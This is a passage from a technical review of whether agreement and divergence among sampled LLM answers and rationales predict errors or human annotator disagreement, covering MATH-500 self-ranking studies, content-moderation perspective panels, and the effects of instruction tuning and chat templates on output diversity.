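Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 0.60 to 0.75 on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong options, two would match 11% of the time. With a collision rate of 0.75, the two people above would be wrong 4.5% of the time when they agreed, nearly as often as on a yes/no question. Reasoning also reduced errors, and on MATH-500 a majority vote removed about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning. But errors that persist after a vote are hard to detect. Althoubi reports that *Too Consistent to Detect* measured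 an AUROC of 0.46 for semantic entropy on errors that every sample repeats, and 0.88 on other errors.

### Ranking a model's own solutions

If the answers all match, the remaining information is in the solutions. Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, don't measure how far the solutions differ. They have the model rank its own solutions several times and check whether the ranking stays the same. The method has five steps:

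1. The model solves the problem five times at a temperature of 0.7. Each prompt asks for a different style: step by step with a self-check, thinking aloud, answering guiding questions, splitting the problem into parts, or using a simpler analogy.
2. A program draws a random spanning tree, which here means four pairs that link all five solutions, such as R1–R2, R2–R3, R2–R4 and R4–R5.
3. The same model, now at temperature zero, reads the two solutions in each pair and picks the better one.
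4. The program turns the four choices into five ranking scores that add up to 1.
5. Steps 2 to 4 run five times with new trees, which takes 20 comparisons.

Step 4 first gives each solution $i$ a strength $\theta_i$. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from pairwise results, the probability that solution $i$ beats solution $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

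The program looks for the strengths that best fit the four choices. It penalises large values because choices along a tree never contradict one another, so the best-fitting strengths would otherwise be infinite. The strengths also give probabilities for the six pairs the model didn't compare. PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, then combines all the probabilities into scores. It follows an imaginary reader who keeps moving between solutions and goes more often to those likely to win. A solution's score is roughly the share of time the reader spends on it.

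If $\pi^{(m)}$ is the set of five scores from trial $m$, $\bar\pi$ is the average over the $M$ trials and $H$ is entropy, the two measures are

$$U_{\text{within}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H[\pi^{(m)}],\qquad U_{\text{across}}=H[\bar\pi]-U_{\text{within}}$$

Within-trial ambiguity is high when no solution scores clearly higher than the others in a single trial. Its maximum is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, when all five solutions score 0.2. Across-trial instability is high when the highest-scoring solution changes between trials. If R1 scored 1 in half of the trials and R2 scored 1 in the other half, the ambiguity would be zero and the instability would be 0.69.

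Chaudhury and colleagues tested five models on eight benchmarks and found that instability and ambiguity relate to accuracy in opposite ways on mathematics. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MATH-500, the rank correlation with the share of the five samples that were right was −0.37 for instability and +0.42 for ambiguity. They interpret the second result much as Wang and colleagues would. In their view, an answer is more likely to be right when there are several plausible solutions and none dominates, and more likely to be wrong when the ranking is unstable.

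### Five faulty solutions to one sum

Their main example is an arithmetic problem with six minus signs in front of a bracket that contains −(−500) × 200, plus 1 at the end. The product is 100,000 and the six minus signs cancel, so the answer is 100,001. All five of Claude's solutions gave −99,999, so the answer entropy was zero.

| Solution | Style | How it reached −100,000 | Score over five trials |
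|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | self-check | counted five minus signs, and repeated the miscount when checking | 0.205–0.265 |
| R2 | thinking aloud | counted five minus signs | 0.180–0.252 |
| R3 | guiding questions | confused the inner minus sign with the outer ones | 0.189–0.255 |
| R4 | sub-problems | gave the number without counting | 0.055–0.212 |
| R5 | analogy | corrected its count, but misread the inner product as negative | 0.161–0.224 |

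The rankings were unstable mainly because of R4. The model rejected it firmly when comparing it with R5 but found it nearly equal to R1, so its score depended on which pairs the tree contained. The model also preferred R1 to R2 in two trials and R2 to R1 in two others, citing clarity for both choices. This is surprising at temperature zero, where the same pair should normally get the same choice. Perhaps the prompt didn't always show the two solutions in the same order.

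Chaudhury and colleagues report an across-trial instability of 0.035 for this problem and about 0.001 for a similar one that all five solutions got right and where the model never reversed a preference. They describe the difference as thirtyfold, but recomputing the values from the scores they print gives about 0.024 and 0.002, roughly a fourteenfold difference. That is still large, but it comes from two selected problems.

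It is debatable how different the five faulty routes are. Chaudhury and colleagues call them structurally different error paths, but they also describe the miscounted minus signs as a shared error. R1 and R2 make the same mistake in the different styles the prompts required.

The correct example also weakens their explanation for the positive correlation. Its within-trial ambiguity was 1.607, almost the maximum, yet by their own account all five solutions did identical arithmetic and differed only in presentation, so the model had no reason to prefer one. High ambiguity can therefore mean that the reasons agree, which is a good sign under the proposal. The correlation could also arise when some solutions are right and others wrong. The model may then prefer the right ones, which lowers the ambiguity on just those questions. Neither explanation involves independent routes confirming one another.

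To check that the signal came from the models' preferences, they replaced the choices with random ones on Math-Synth, their set of 993 arithmetic problems. For three of the models, the AUROCs of both measures fell to about 0.5. For DeepSeek R1, instability's AUROC fell only from 0.840 to 0.747, so most of the measure's apparent predictive power came from something other than the choices.

### Looking facts up

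The signal disappears on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from supplied documents. One question asks for the university where the group that recorded a Christmas song with Kristen Bell originated. All five solutions identified the group as Straight No Chaser but gave no answer, because the documents didn't mention the university. The reference answer is Indiana University, so they count as wrong. The five rankings were almost flat and almost identical, because the model was comparing five versions of the same search. In a second example, about a creature of American folklore, all five solutions also gave no answer, but the study counts them as correct. Comparing the samples can't separate these cases, because the model declined to answer every time in both.

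Over the whole benchmark, adding instability or ambiguity to answer entropy made the ranking worse for the strongest models. For Claude, the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, where higher is better, fell from 0.839 to 0.742. *Eigen-Agent* (2025) describes a system in which several copies of a model propose solutions. Accuracy rose with agreement among the proposals, with a slope of 0.85 on reasoning tasks but 0.37 on retrieval tasks. The paper concludes that retrieval benefits from diversity, but the positive slope means that accuracy rose with agreement there too.

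### Comparing the signals

Chaudhury and colleagues compared structural uncertainty with three simpler signals computed from the same kind of samples. The first is answer entropy, which measures label disagreement. For the second, which they call verbalised confidence, a verifying model reads each of the five solutions, passes or fails it and gives a confidence, and the score averages the results. This differs from asking the model for a number along with its answer. The third is embedding dispersion, which measures rationale divergence directly because the embeddings cover the full solution text, as their appendix specifies. The table gives the AUROCs on MATH-500.

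| Model | Answer entropy | Verifier's confidence | Embedding dispersion | Instability | Instability plus answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.843 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.759 | 0.603 | 0.546 | 0.640 | 0.784 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.694 | 0.645 | 0.460 | 0.529 | 0.718 |
| Amazon Nova Premier | 0.839 | 0.715 | 0.695 | 0.609 | 0.871 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.817 | 0.684 | 0.717 | 0.608 | 0.853 |

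Answer entropy is the best single signal for every model. On Math-Synth its AUROC ranges from 0.90 to 0.995, while that of embedding dispersion ranges from 0.46 to 0.93. The embeddings were at a disadvantage because the five prompts made the solutions look different on every question, whether or not the reasoning differed. Some figures for the simpler signals change by 0.04 or more between the study's tables, so small gaps mean little.

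Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, found another reason why embeddings do badly on mathematics. A single wrong digit hardly changes the embedding of a long solution. Liu and colleagues embedded full solutions to the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME and compared pairs that ended in different answers. Of the 403 pairs, 76% had a cosine similarity above 0.95. In one geometry problem, a correct solution and two wrong ones had similarities of 0.997 or more. The test shows that a cut-off of 0.95 would merge most of these pairs. It doesn't show that embeddings carry no information, because Liu and colleagues don't give the similarity of solutions with the same answer.

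### A label that favours answer entropy

The comparison also has a bias built into it. Chaudhury and colleagues count a question as unreliable if any of its five samples is wrong. When two answers differ, at least one of them must be wrong, so every question with disagreeing answers is unreliable by definition. Answer entropy puts all of these questions above the reliable ones, which have an entropy of zero. It can fail only on questions where all five samples give the same wrong answer, because these also have an entropy of zero and tie with the reliable ones. A tie counts as half in the AUROC, so

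$$\text{AUROC}=1-\frac{u}{2}$$

where $u$ is the share of unreliable questions on which the five samples agree. Suppose that 40 of 100 questions are unreliable, and the answers split on 30 of them and agree on 10. Then $u$ is 0.25 and the AUROC is 0.875, however easy or hard the questions are. The score can't fall below 0.5.

By the same formula, GPT-OSS's 0.694 on MATH-500 implies that its answers agreed on about 61% of its unreliable questions. For Claude the figure is about 37%. The proposal is supposed to catch these unanimous errors, but Chaudhury and colleagues don't report how well instability ranks them against unanimous right answers.

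The combined AUROCs in the last column of the table allow a rough estimate of how well instability separates wrong unanimous answers from right ones. Adding instability to answer entropy mostly reorders the unanimous questions, because even one dissenting sample out of five gives an entropy of 0.50, much larger than typical instability scores. On MATH-500, the estimated AUROC for unanimous answers is about 0.54 to 0.60, depending on the model, which is close to the 0.587 for rationale agreement on medical questions. On Math-Synth, the estimate ranges from 0.48 for GPT-OSS to 0.98 for Nova, but unanimous errors are rarer there and the inconsistent figures affect the estimate more.

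A looser label changes the result. An agency would act on the majority verdict, so it would want to know when at most two of five samples are right. Chaudhury and colleagues report this version for three benchmarks, using the score that combines ambiguity with answer entropy. The averages over the five models and three benchmarks are:

| A question is unreliable if | Answer entropy | Ambiguity combined with answer entropy |
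|---|---|---|
| any sample is wrong | 0.893 | 0.905 |
| at most three samples are right | 0.867 | 0.872 |
| at most two samples are right | 0.792 | 0.788 |

The 20 extra comparisons per question brought a small gain under the strict label and none under the label closest to a real decision, where the combined score was better in two of the fifteen cases, tied in six and worse in seven.

Chaudhury and colleagues also conclude that the gains are largest where errors are systematic, meaning that the samples agree on a wrong answer. But their two largest gains in the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, for Nova on the AMC 2023 contest and Qwen on the 2025 AIME, don't fit this. Answer entropy had an AUROC of 1.00 in both cases, so by the formula above there were no unanimous errors. The improvement must have come from ranking questions better when their sampled answers already differed.

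### Whether solutions with the same wrong answer share a mistake

The proposal assumes that a model without a sound basis for its verdict gives a different justification each time. Liu and colleagues tested a very similar assumption while trying to improve reinforcement learning, in which a model produces a group of solutions to each problem and gets a reward for the correct ones. Liu and colleagues wanted to penalise common mistakes more heavily than rare ones. Identifying the mistakes in every solution would take too much computation, so they grouped wrong solutions by final answer and checked whether the answer was a good stand-in for the mistake.

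They sampled 32 solutions to each problem from six sets of contest mathematics. A judging model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, was given pairs of wrong solutions along with the problem and the correct answer. It judged whether both solutions failed because of the same fundamental logical error, ignoring differences in phrasing. For each problem, they compared how often solutions with the same wrong answer shared a mistake with how often solutions with different wrong answers did. In 94% of the 127 problems with enough wrong answers to compare, solutions with the same wrong answer shared a mistake more often. Solutions with the same wrong answer also shared more three-word sequences.

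One problem asks for the sum of all radii at which a circle with a given centre is tangent to a parabola. There are two such radii, 9 and 41, so the answer is 50. All 32 solutions found both critical values. Nine kept only the smallest distance and answered 9. Four mistook the larger value for the smallest and answered 41. Six accepted one radius and its negative and answered 0. The solutions within each of these groups followed nearly the same steps.

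This is evidence against the assumption, and it fits the pneumonia question, where all eight rationales shared one mistake.

However, the 94% figure doesn't support the stronger claim by Liu and colleagues that identical wrong answers predominantly come from similar reasoning. It is the share of problems where same-answer pairs share a mistake more often than other pairs do, so it would include a problem where the rates are only 30% and 10%. The judge also saw whole solutions, presumably including the final answers, so it may have treated matching answers as a sign of matching mistakes.

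Judging models make errors on this task as well. In *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025), a model judging whether two solutions used the same reasoning matched human labels on 78 of 100 pairs. Of the 50 pairs that humans labeled the same, it called 13 different, and of the 50 they labeled different, it called 9 the same. Random errors of this size would shrink a real difference between the two rates but wouldn't create one. People find the question hard too. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), annotators with engineering backgrounds agreed on 80% of items about whether two correct solutions took the same approach.

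The result may also depend on the kind of answer. Two unrelated mistakes on a contest problem seldom lead to the same number, but a yes/no decision has only one wrong answer, so samples that are wrong for different reasons still agree. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that two solutions can reach the same wrong answer through entirely different errors. Their own grouping of computer code combines such errors, because it labels every program that runs but fails a test "wrong answer", whatever the fault. Varied reasons could therefore be a better warning in decisions with a fixed list of answers than in mathematics, although the effect was weak for the medical questions, which also have such a list.

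*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) shows that different errors can lead to the same wrong answer. It uses a language model to write several lines of reasoning that could have led a seventh-grade student to a given wrong answer, then groups them by misconception. It does not measure how often models' own wrong answers have several causes. The method also has to filter out two kinds of bad explanation that arise when a model writes reasons for an answer it has already been given. Some reach or approach the correct solution and then add an unmotivated step to get the required answer, and others contain arithmetic that makes no sense except as a way to reach that answer. If a model invents reasons for a decision that is already fixed, its rationales may have the same defects, which a reviewer could find in a single rationale without comparing it to others.

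## Content moderation, where reviewers themselves disagree

Exam questions and contest problems come with an answer key, so researchers can check whether varied reasons accompany wrong verdicts. Decisions about offensive posts often have no such key. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) describes a comment, from a dataset of offensive language, that objects to men who call their girlfriends degrading names. Three of its five annotators rated it not offensive and two rated it offensive, apparently because it repeats the words it condemns. If researchers treat the majority label as the truth, a model that answers "not offensive" is right, but a platform might still want a person to review the comment because the annotators were split.

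Studies of moderation therefore often test whether a warning signal predicts disagreement among human annotators. In these studies, AUROC is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen contested post above a randomly chosen uncontested one.

### Predicting error and predicting disagreement

A signal can do well on one of these targets and badly on the other. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an item that 60% of annotators label one way and 40% the other. A model that picks the majority label with 100% confidence is correct and perfectly calibrated against that label, but its confidence does not reflect the 40% who disagree.

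One study compared two ways of getting a model to predict how people would split on hate speech, emotions in posts and preferences between chatbot answers. The first asked the model what share of annotators would choose a label, and the second asked it ten times for the most likely human label and counted the answers. The stated share tracked the variance among annotators better in 95% of 120 comparisons. Counting samples was usually better at finding the majority label, with the stated share doing better in only 28% of those comparisons. Agreement among samples shows how consistently the model chooses one label, and the samples may agree even when people don't. This fits the earlier finding on tweets, where models repeated their own labels far more reliably than they matched the human majority.

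Contested posts and classifier errors do overlap. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Agaba and Amiyo trained two text classifiers on posts labelled for hateful and offensive language. Both matched the majority label on about 80% of the posts whose annotators agreed and about 58% of the others. A signal that finds contested posts will therefore also find many errors against the majority label, partly because the majority on a contested post is narrow.

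Human disagreement also has several causes, only some of which concern values. *Diverging Preferences* traces most disagreement in human preference datasets to factors such as vague task instructions and response style. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disputes among Reddit moderators, cites earlier research in which moderators applied seemingly clear rules differently depending on a user's history and intent. Some annotators are careless, and when a post has only a few ratings, one careless rating can make it look contested.

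Zhang and Çöltekin propose an index for the case where annotators form two opposing camps. On a scale divided into low, middle and high ratings, it is

$$\text{Opposition}=2\cdot\min(P_{\text{low}},P_{\text{high}})\cdot(1-P_{\text{mid}})$$

where each $P$ is the share of annotators in that part of the scale. If three of six annotators give the lowest rating and three the highest, the index is 1. If two choose each of low, middle and high, it is 0.44. The variance of the ratings falls less steeply, from 1.2 to 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 2. Zhang and Çöltekin trained small models to predict the ratings from the text of a post, and these models gave posts with an index near 1 a predicted value of only about 0.4. One explanation they offer is that sharp splits partly come from annotators' ideology and experience, which the text does not reveal. A language model's rationales have the same limitation,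 because the model also works from the text alone.

### Five perspectives and four states

Wawer and Chudziak compare rationales from five different prompts to predict human disagreement. Each prompt emphasises either harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law, and each rationale contains an interpretation of the post, a list of the relevant considerations and an explanation of the trade-offs between values. The differences among the five rationales therefore come largely from the prompts, whereas repeated samples from one prompt differ only by chance.

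Two tests sort each post into one of four states. The rationales count as similar if their mean similarity is at least 0.72, and the verdicts count as agreeing if at least four of the five match. With two possible verdicts, only a 3–2 vote fails the second test. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) assigns an action to each state.

| State | Rationales | Verdicts | Action |
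|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | similar | agree | decide automatically |
| Divergent agreement | dissimilar | agree | decide automatically and keep the different explanations |
| Divergent disagreement | dissimilar | split | get more context or run another round of deliberation |
| Convergent disagreement | similar | split | send the post to a person |

When the runs describe a post in similar terms but reach different verdicts, Wawer and Chudziak infer that the runs weigh values differently, for example protection from abuse against freedom of speech. A better model would not settle that conflict, so a person should decide. If both the rationales and the verdicts differ, the runs may be reading the post in different ways, and more context might help. If the rationales differ but the verdicts agree, Wawer and Chudziak regard the verdict as robust and keep all the explanations,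 because different people may need different ones.

Other rules can override these defaults. A person reviews any post that is high-risk or covered by a legal requirement, whatever its state. A low-risk post can receive an automatic decision even after a 3–2 vote if human review is expensive.

The studies use the post "These people have completely lost touch with reality and are destroying everything we built" to illustrate convergent disagreement. In the version Wawer and Chudziak presented in April in *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, the harm prompt gave a verdict of remove because the post dehumanises an out-group, and the community-norms prompt did so because it resembles hostile rhetoric. The other three prompts gave a verdict of keep because the post names no protected group and makes no threat. The mean similarity was 0.78, so the system sends the post to a person. Human annotators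 also split sharply over it, with a disagreement of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

But the post doesn't identify "these people", and the rest of the conversation might. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that missing context could explain the split as well as competing values could. If context is missing, the right action is to fetch the conversation, but their rules call for that only when the rationales are dissimilar.

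### The test on 1,000 posts

In their October study, Wawer and Chudziak used GPT-5.4-Nano to run the method on 1,000 English posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which keeps every annotator's rating. They measured human disagreement as the standard deviation of the ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1, and counted the quarter of posts with the most disagreement as contested.

Besides AUROC, they report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged posts that are contested) and recall (the share of contested posts that the system flags).

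| Signal | Correlation with human disagreement | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale divergence, five perspectives | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Vote entropy, five perspectives | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Stated confidence, one run | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Vote share, ten samples of one prompt | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples of one prompt | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Four states | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
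| Supervised classifier | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The supervised classifier combines the similarity scores, votes and stated confidence, and was trained on 200 other posts with known human disagreement. The four states do about as well without that training, although Wawer and Chudziak chose the 0.72 cut-off using another 200 such posts. With 1,000 posts, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02. The lead over rationale divergence (0.04) and vote entropy (0.06) is probably real but modest.

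The rows for repeated samples are the closest to the original proposal. With only two possible verdicts, semantic entropy over the verdicts would be the same as ordinary entropy, so the semantic entropy version presumably groups the text of the answers. If so, taking the reasons into account raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.67, an increase within the margin of error.

It is unclear which posts the system flagged to reach an F1 of 0.59. If 250 of the 1,000 posts were contested, flagging all 1,000 would give an F1 of 0.40, and flagging the 762 with split verdicts would give at most 0.49, even if they included every contested post. The system must then have flagged a smaller group. If it flagged only the 127 posts with similar rationales and split verdicts, as the June rules suggest, about 111 of them (88%) must have been contested. That would be surprisingly many, since average human disagreement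 was 0.81 among those 127 posts and 0.73 among the other split posts. However, the sample over-represents some levels of disagreement, so more than a quarter of it may have been contested, which would raise the 0.49 limit. The study does not report precision and recall, which would settle the question.

The June study reports precision and recall for 600 posts, a third of which counted as contested. Flagging by state had a precision of 40.1% and a recall of 84.5%, so it flagged about 420 posts, or 70% of the sample. Rationale divergence alone had a precision of 34.7% and a recall of 91.5%, so it flagged about 88%. Random selection would have a precision of 33.3%, so on this test divergence was almost useless for deciding which posts people should review.

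Simpler methods may predict disagreement just as well. Zhang and Çöltekin used the same corpus, keeping 5,990 posts with about 11 annotators each. Their small models took only an embedding of the post as input, with no verdicts or rationales, and most were trained on ratings of about 3,000 posts. The rank correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.42 to 0.45, compared with 0.44 for the four states and 0.41 for rationale divergence. This comparison is rough because the samples differ, but Ni and colleagues found something similar on another hate-speech corpus. Their best fine-tuned small model had a correlation of 0.55 with annotator variance, and the best language model had 0.46. A platform that already has several ratings for each of thousands of posts could probably predict disagreement from the text, without generating five rationales per post.

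The comparison also omits the method that worked best for Ni and colleagues, which is to ask the model what share of annotators would choose each label. In Wawer and Chudziak's stated-confidence baseline, the model rates its confidence in its own verdict, which can be high even when it predicts that many people would object. Asking for the share takes one call per post instead of five.

### Other models and panels

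The test gave similar results with two other models. The F1 of the four states was 0.59 with GPT-5.4-Nano, 0.57 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.58 with MiniMax M3. Rationale divergence alone scored 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. With all three models, convergent disagreement had the strongest association with human disagreement and divergent agreement had the weakest.

Changing the panel made more difference.

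| Panel | F1 of the four states | Difference from rationale divergence alone |
|---|---|---|
| All five perspectives | 0.59 | +0.08 |
| Seven, adding procedure and the victim's view | 0.60 | +0.08 |
| Random swap of perspectives | 0.56 | +0.05 |
| Three, without law and community norms | 0.55 | +0.06 |
| Four, without free expression | 0.54 | +0.05 |
| Four, without harm | 0.53 | +0.04 |
| Five identical prompts | 0.50 | −0.01 |

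Removing either the harm or the free expression perspective, which tend to pull in opposite directions, hurt performance more than removing the law and community norms perspectives together. The panels are not strictly comparable, though. If agreement still requires 80% of the verdicts, a panel of three or four must be unanimous, while a panel of five can have one dissenter.

Five prompts run on one model also share that model's tendencies. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes ran the same content through seven moderation systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Perspective API, and found that the outcome depended heavily on the choice of system. A panel of prompts run on one model can therefore agree on a post that another model would treat differently.

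How a model was trained may also matter. Ni and colleagues compared models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, with counterparts trained on human preferences. On items where people strongly disagreed, the models trained on checkable answers came closer to the human split in only 18% of 50 comparisons. In a sample of 40 items where the two types of model gave different predictions, those models' predictions usually rested on the assumption that all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way. Such a model might give less varied verdicts on contested posts, even when prompted with different perspectives.

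### One verdict for different reasons

In the June test, human disagreement was lowest on posts where dissimilar rationales led to the same verdict. The original proposal treats this combination as a warning. The April and October tests showed the same ordering. The table gives the average human disagreement in each state, with the number of posts in brackets.

| Rationales | Verdicts | April | June | October |
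|---|---|---|---|---|
| dissimilar | agree | 0.356 (131) | 0.351 (118) | 0.34 (197) |
| similar | agree | 0.667 (23) | 0.638 (24) | 0.59 (41) |
| dissimilar | split | 0.763 (361) | 0.751 (382) | 0.73 (635) |
| similar | split | 0.813 (85) | 0.782 (76) | 0.81 (127) |

Among the June posts with agreeing verdicts, a platform following the proposal would send the 118 with dissimilar rationales to a person and decide the 24 with similar rationales itself, even though people disagreed far more about those 24. Wawer and Chudziak expected people to disagree more when rationales were similar, but they also call agreeing verdicts with similar rationales the most straightforward case for an automatic decision. That is hard to defend when human disagreement on these posts is closer to the level for posts with split verdicts than to 0.351.

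Only 24 posts fell into that state, so the figure of 0.638 is uncertain. The other two tests support it, but all three used the same corpus and probably share some posts, so they are not independent. The gap between the two kinds of split is less certain. It was not statistically significant in April, when the four expected levels merged into two, one for agreeing verdicts and one for split verdicts. *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans* accordingly reports in its abstract that rationale divergence only weakly predicts human conflict, while agreement among the verdicts has a large effect.

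The October averages are also hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.68 for rationale divergence. Human disagreement was higher on the 168 posts with similar rationales, averaging 0.76, than on the 832 with dissimilar ones, where it averaged 0.64. Both results can hold only if human disagreement rises with divergence among the 832 posts but is also high among the 168 least divergent ones. Wawer and Chudziak do not discuss this.

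The prompts may explain why dissimilar rationales went with human agreement. If a post wishes everyone a good morning, all five verdicts are keep, but the rationales differ because each prompt covers a different issue. The harm rationale is that nobody is hurt, the legal rationale is that no law applies, and the free-expression rationale is that the post is ordinary speech. A post that calls for a massacre would likewise get five verdicts of remove on several grounds. Human annotators would agree about both posts. Rationales that are similar despite the different prompts are less common, and may occur when a single feature of the post, such as a quoted slur or an unnamed group, dominates all five. People may also disagree about that feature.

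The counts fit this explanation. In the June and October tests, about five in six posts had dissimilar rationales, so dissimilarity was the method's normal result. The April study set the cut-off one standard deviation above the average similarity, which would put about one post in six above it if the scores followed a bell curve. In both tests, verdicts agreed on about 24% of posts, whether or not the rationales were similar.

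Agreement among the verdicts is unusual for the same reason. In October, 76% of posts got a 3–2 vote, more than the 62.5% that five coin tosses would give. Prompts that favour removal and prompts that favour keeping a post routinely produce such splits, so four matching verdicts probably mean the post was clear enough to outweigh the prompts. Wawer and Chudziak haven't tested this explanation directly, but they list separating differences in vocabulary from differences in reasoning as future work.

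None of this necessarily holds for repeated samples of one prompt, as in the benefits case. Nothing in that prompt makes one sample discuss residence and another savings, so the rationales would normally be similar. If they differ, there must be another explanation, such as several failed conditions or invented grounds. Four different grounds are therefore a more plausible warning when they come from one prompt than when they come from prompts that asked for different grounds.

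The row for five identical prompts is the only direct evidence on this. The advantage of the four states disappeared, while rationale divergence alone still had an F1 of 0.51, the same as with five perspectives. The study doesn't report the average human disagreement in each state for that panel, so we don't know whether differing reasons for one verdict still mark the least contested posts. In the medical exams, which used repeated samples of one prompt, wrong unanimous verdicts came with slightly more varied reasons than right ones, but that test measured error rather than human disagreement. A platform that samples a single prompt would need to measure human disagreement in each state on its own posts before automating decisions on those with one verdict and differing reasons.

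## Why rationales diverge or agree for reasons unrelated to error

Sampling one prompt repeatedly removes the variety that came from using five moderation perspectives, but the amount of variation still depends on how the developer trained the model, the required format, the length of the answers and the temperature. Each of these can raise or lower a divergence score without changing the error rate. If any of them changes between March and June, a claim that scores 1.32 in March may warrant a different amount of doubt from one that scores 1.32 in June.

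### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a model on example answers, and often also on which of two answers people prefer. Both narrow the range of responses. Proskurina and colleagues measured the effect on rationales by comparing the base and tuned versions of three models. The table gives accuracy and 1 minus Self-BLEU, their word-based measure of how much five rationales differ. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions.

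| Model | Questions | Rationale diversity, base → tuned | Accuracy, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 0.695 → 0.598 | 80.6% → 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.671 → 0.628 | 71.8% → 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 0.734 → 0.654 | 85.2% → 82.5% |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 0.813 → 0.626 | 80.1% → 83.4% |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 0.803 → 0.626 | 59.6% → 59.7% |
| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | 0.833 → 0.745 | 57.4% → 69.2% |
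| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Easy | 0.783 → 0.720 | 82.2% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 0.795 → 0.719 | 64.1% → 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.814 → 0.773 | 70.8% → 75.9% |

Diversity fell in all nine comparisons, while accuracy moved by one point or less in four of them. Stated confidence can also change without a change in accuracy, as when Llama's average on ARC-Easy rose from 49.2% to 90.4%.

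Tuned models also write longer rationales and sometimes choose different answers, and either could change the wording. To control for this, Proskurina and colleagues took the CommonsenseQA questions on which both versions chose the same answer and cut the rationales to matching lengths. This reduced the drop from 0.080 to 0.036 for Qwen, from 0.088 to 0.069 for Mistral, and from 0.041 to 0.012 for Llama. So for Llama, length and answer choice may account for up to 70% of the apparent change.

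Some of what remains is probably paraphrase, since the measure counts words. Some evidence suggests that the content of the reasons narrows as well. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) sampled ten long arguments per question at a temperature of 0.9 and inferred from each which values the model favoured. For most models, the ten arguments agreed more closely on values after tuning.

A review threshold chosen for one model may therefore not work for another. Suppose the bank runs the tuned Llama, reviews every case with a rationale diversity above 0.70, and then switches to the tuned Mistral. On MMLU questions, average rationale diversity is 0.719 for Llama and 0.626 for Mistral, so the reviewers would probably see far fewer cases after the switch, although Mistral makes more mistakes.

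A new cut-off for each model version may not fix this, because tuning does not lower every score by the same amount. On ARC-Easy, tuning lowered the diversity of Llama's rationales on 72% of the questions and raised it on the other 28%. Chance explains some of this, because five rationales are a small sample, but tuning may also change which cases look most doubtful. Proskurina and colleagues did not test how well divergence predicts errors in either version, so the effect on the AUROC is unknown.

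A new entropy cut-off can't help when all the sampled answers to a question fall into one group, because entropy is then zero. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, a preprint by an independent researcher, sampled repeated answers to 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouped them by shared pairs of letters. All the answers fell into one group on 1.0% of the questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% with the tuned version.

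The size of the effect depends on how the developer tuned the model. In one Mistral-based series, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after training on example answers and 4.0% after training on preferences. A Llama-based series with a different recipe ended at 0.5%. Liu tested answers instead of rationales, and the results depend heavily on the grouping rule. In the full set of 790 questions, all the answers fell into one group for 40% of questions when the rule compared letter pairs and 79% when it compared embeddings.

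Moderation platforms have another reason to check, because *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that tuned models' uncertainty scores match human uncertainty less well than their base versions' scores do on nearly every measure.

### Output format

Software normally wraps a request to a chat model in a template that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant, and this template makes outputs more alike. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five tuned models on nine open-ended tasks with and without the template, at a temperature of 1.0. Outputs were more varied without it in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. When Llama 3 answered questions such as how muscles grow, the average embedding distance between its answers was 0.21 without the template and 0.14 with it. Replacing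 the markers with meaningless ones, or with plain role labels, recovered only part of the variety. Several of the tasks were story writing, which leaves more room to vary than a benefits decision does, so the effect on rationales may be smaller.

The prompt's instructions about how to present reasons also matter. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, tested this with medical questions answered by three agents, which were instances of one model that could read one another's answers. In their opening example, all three correctly recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but give incompatible explanations of how the drug works.

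To measure such differences they introduced Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment (CARA), which considers only the agents that voted for the majority answer. A program splits each rationale into steps and compares every step with the steps of the other rationales:

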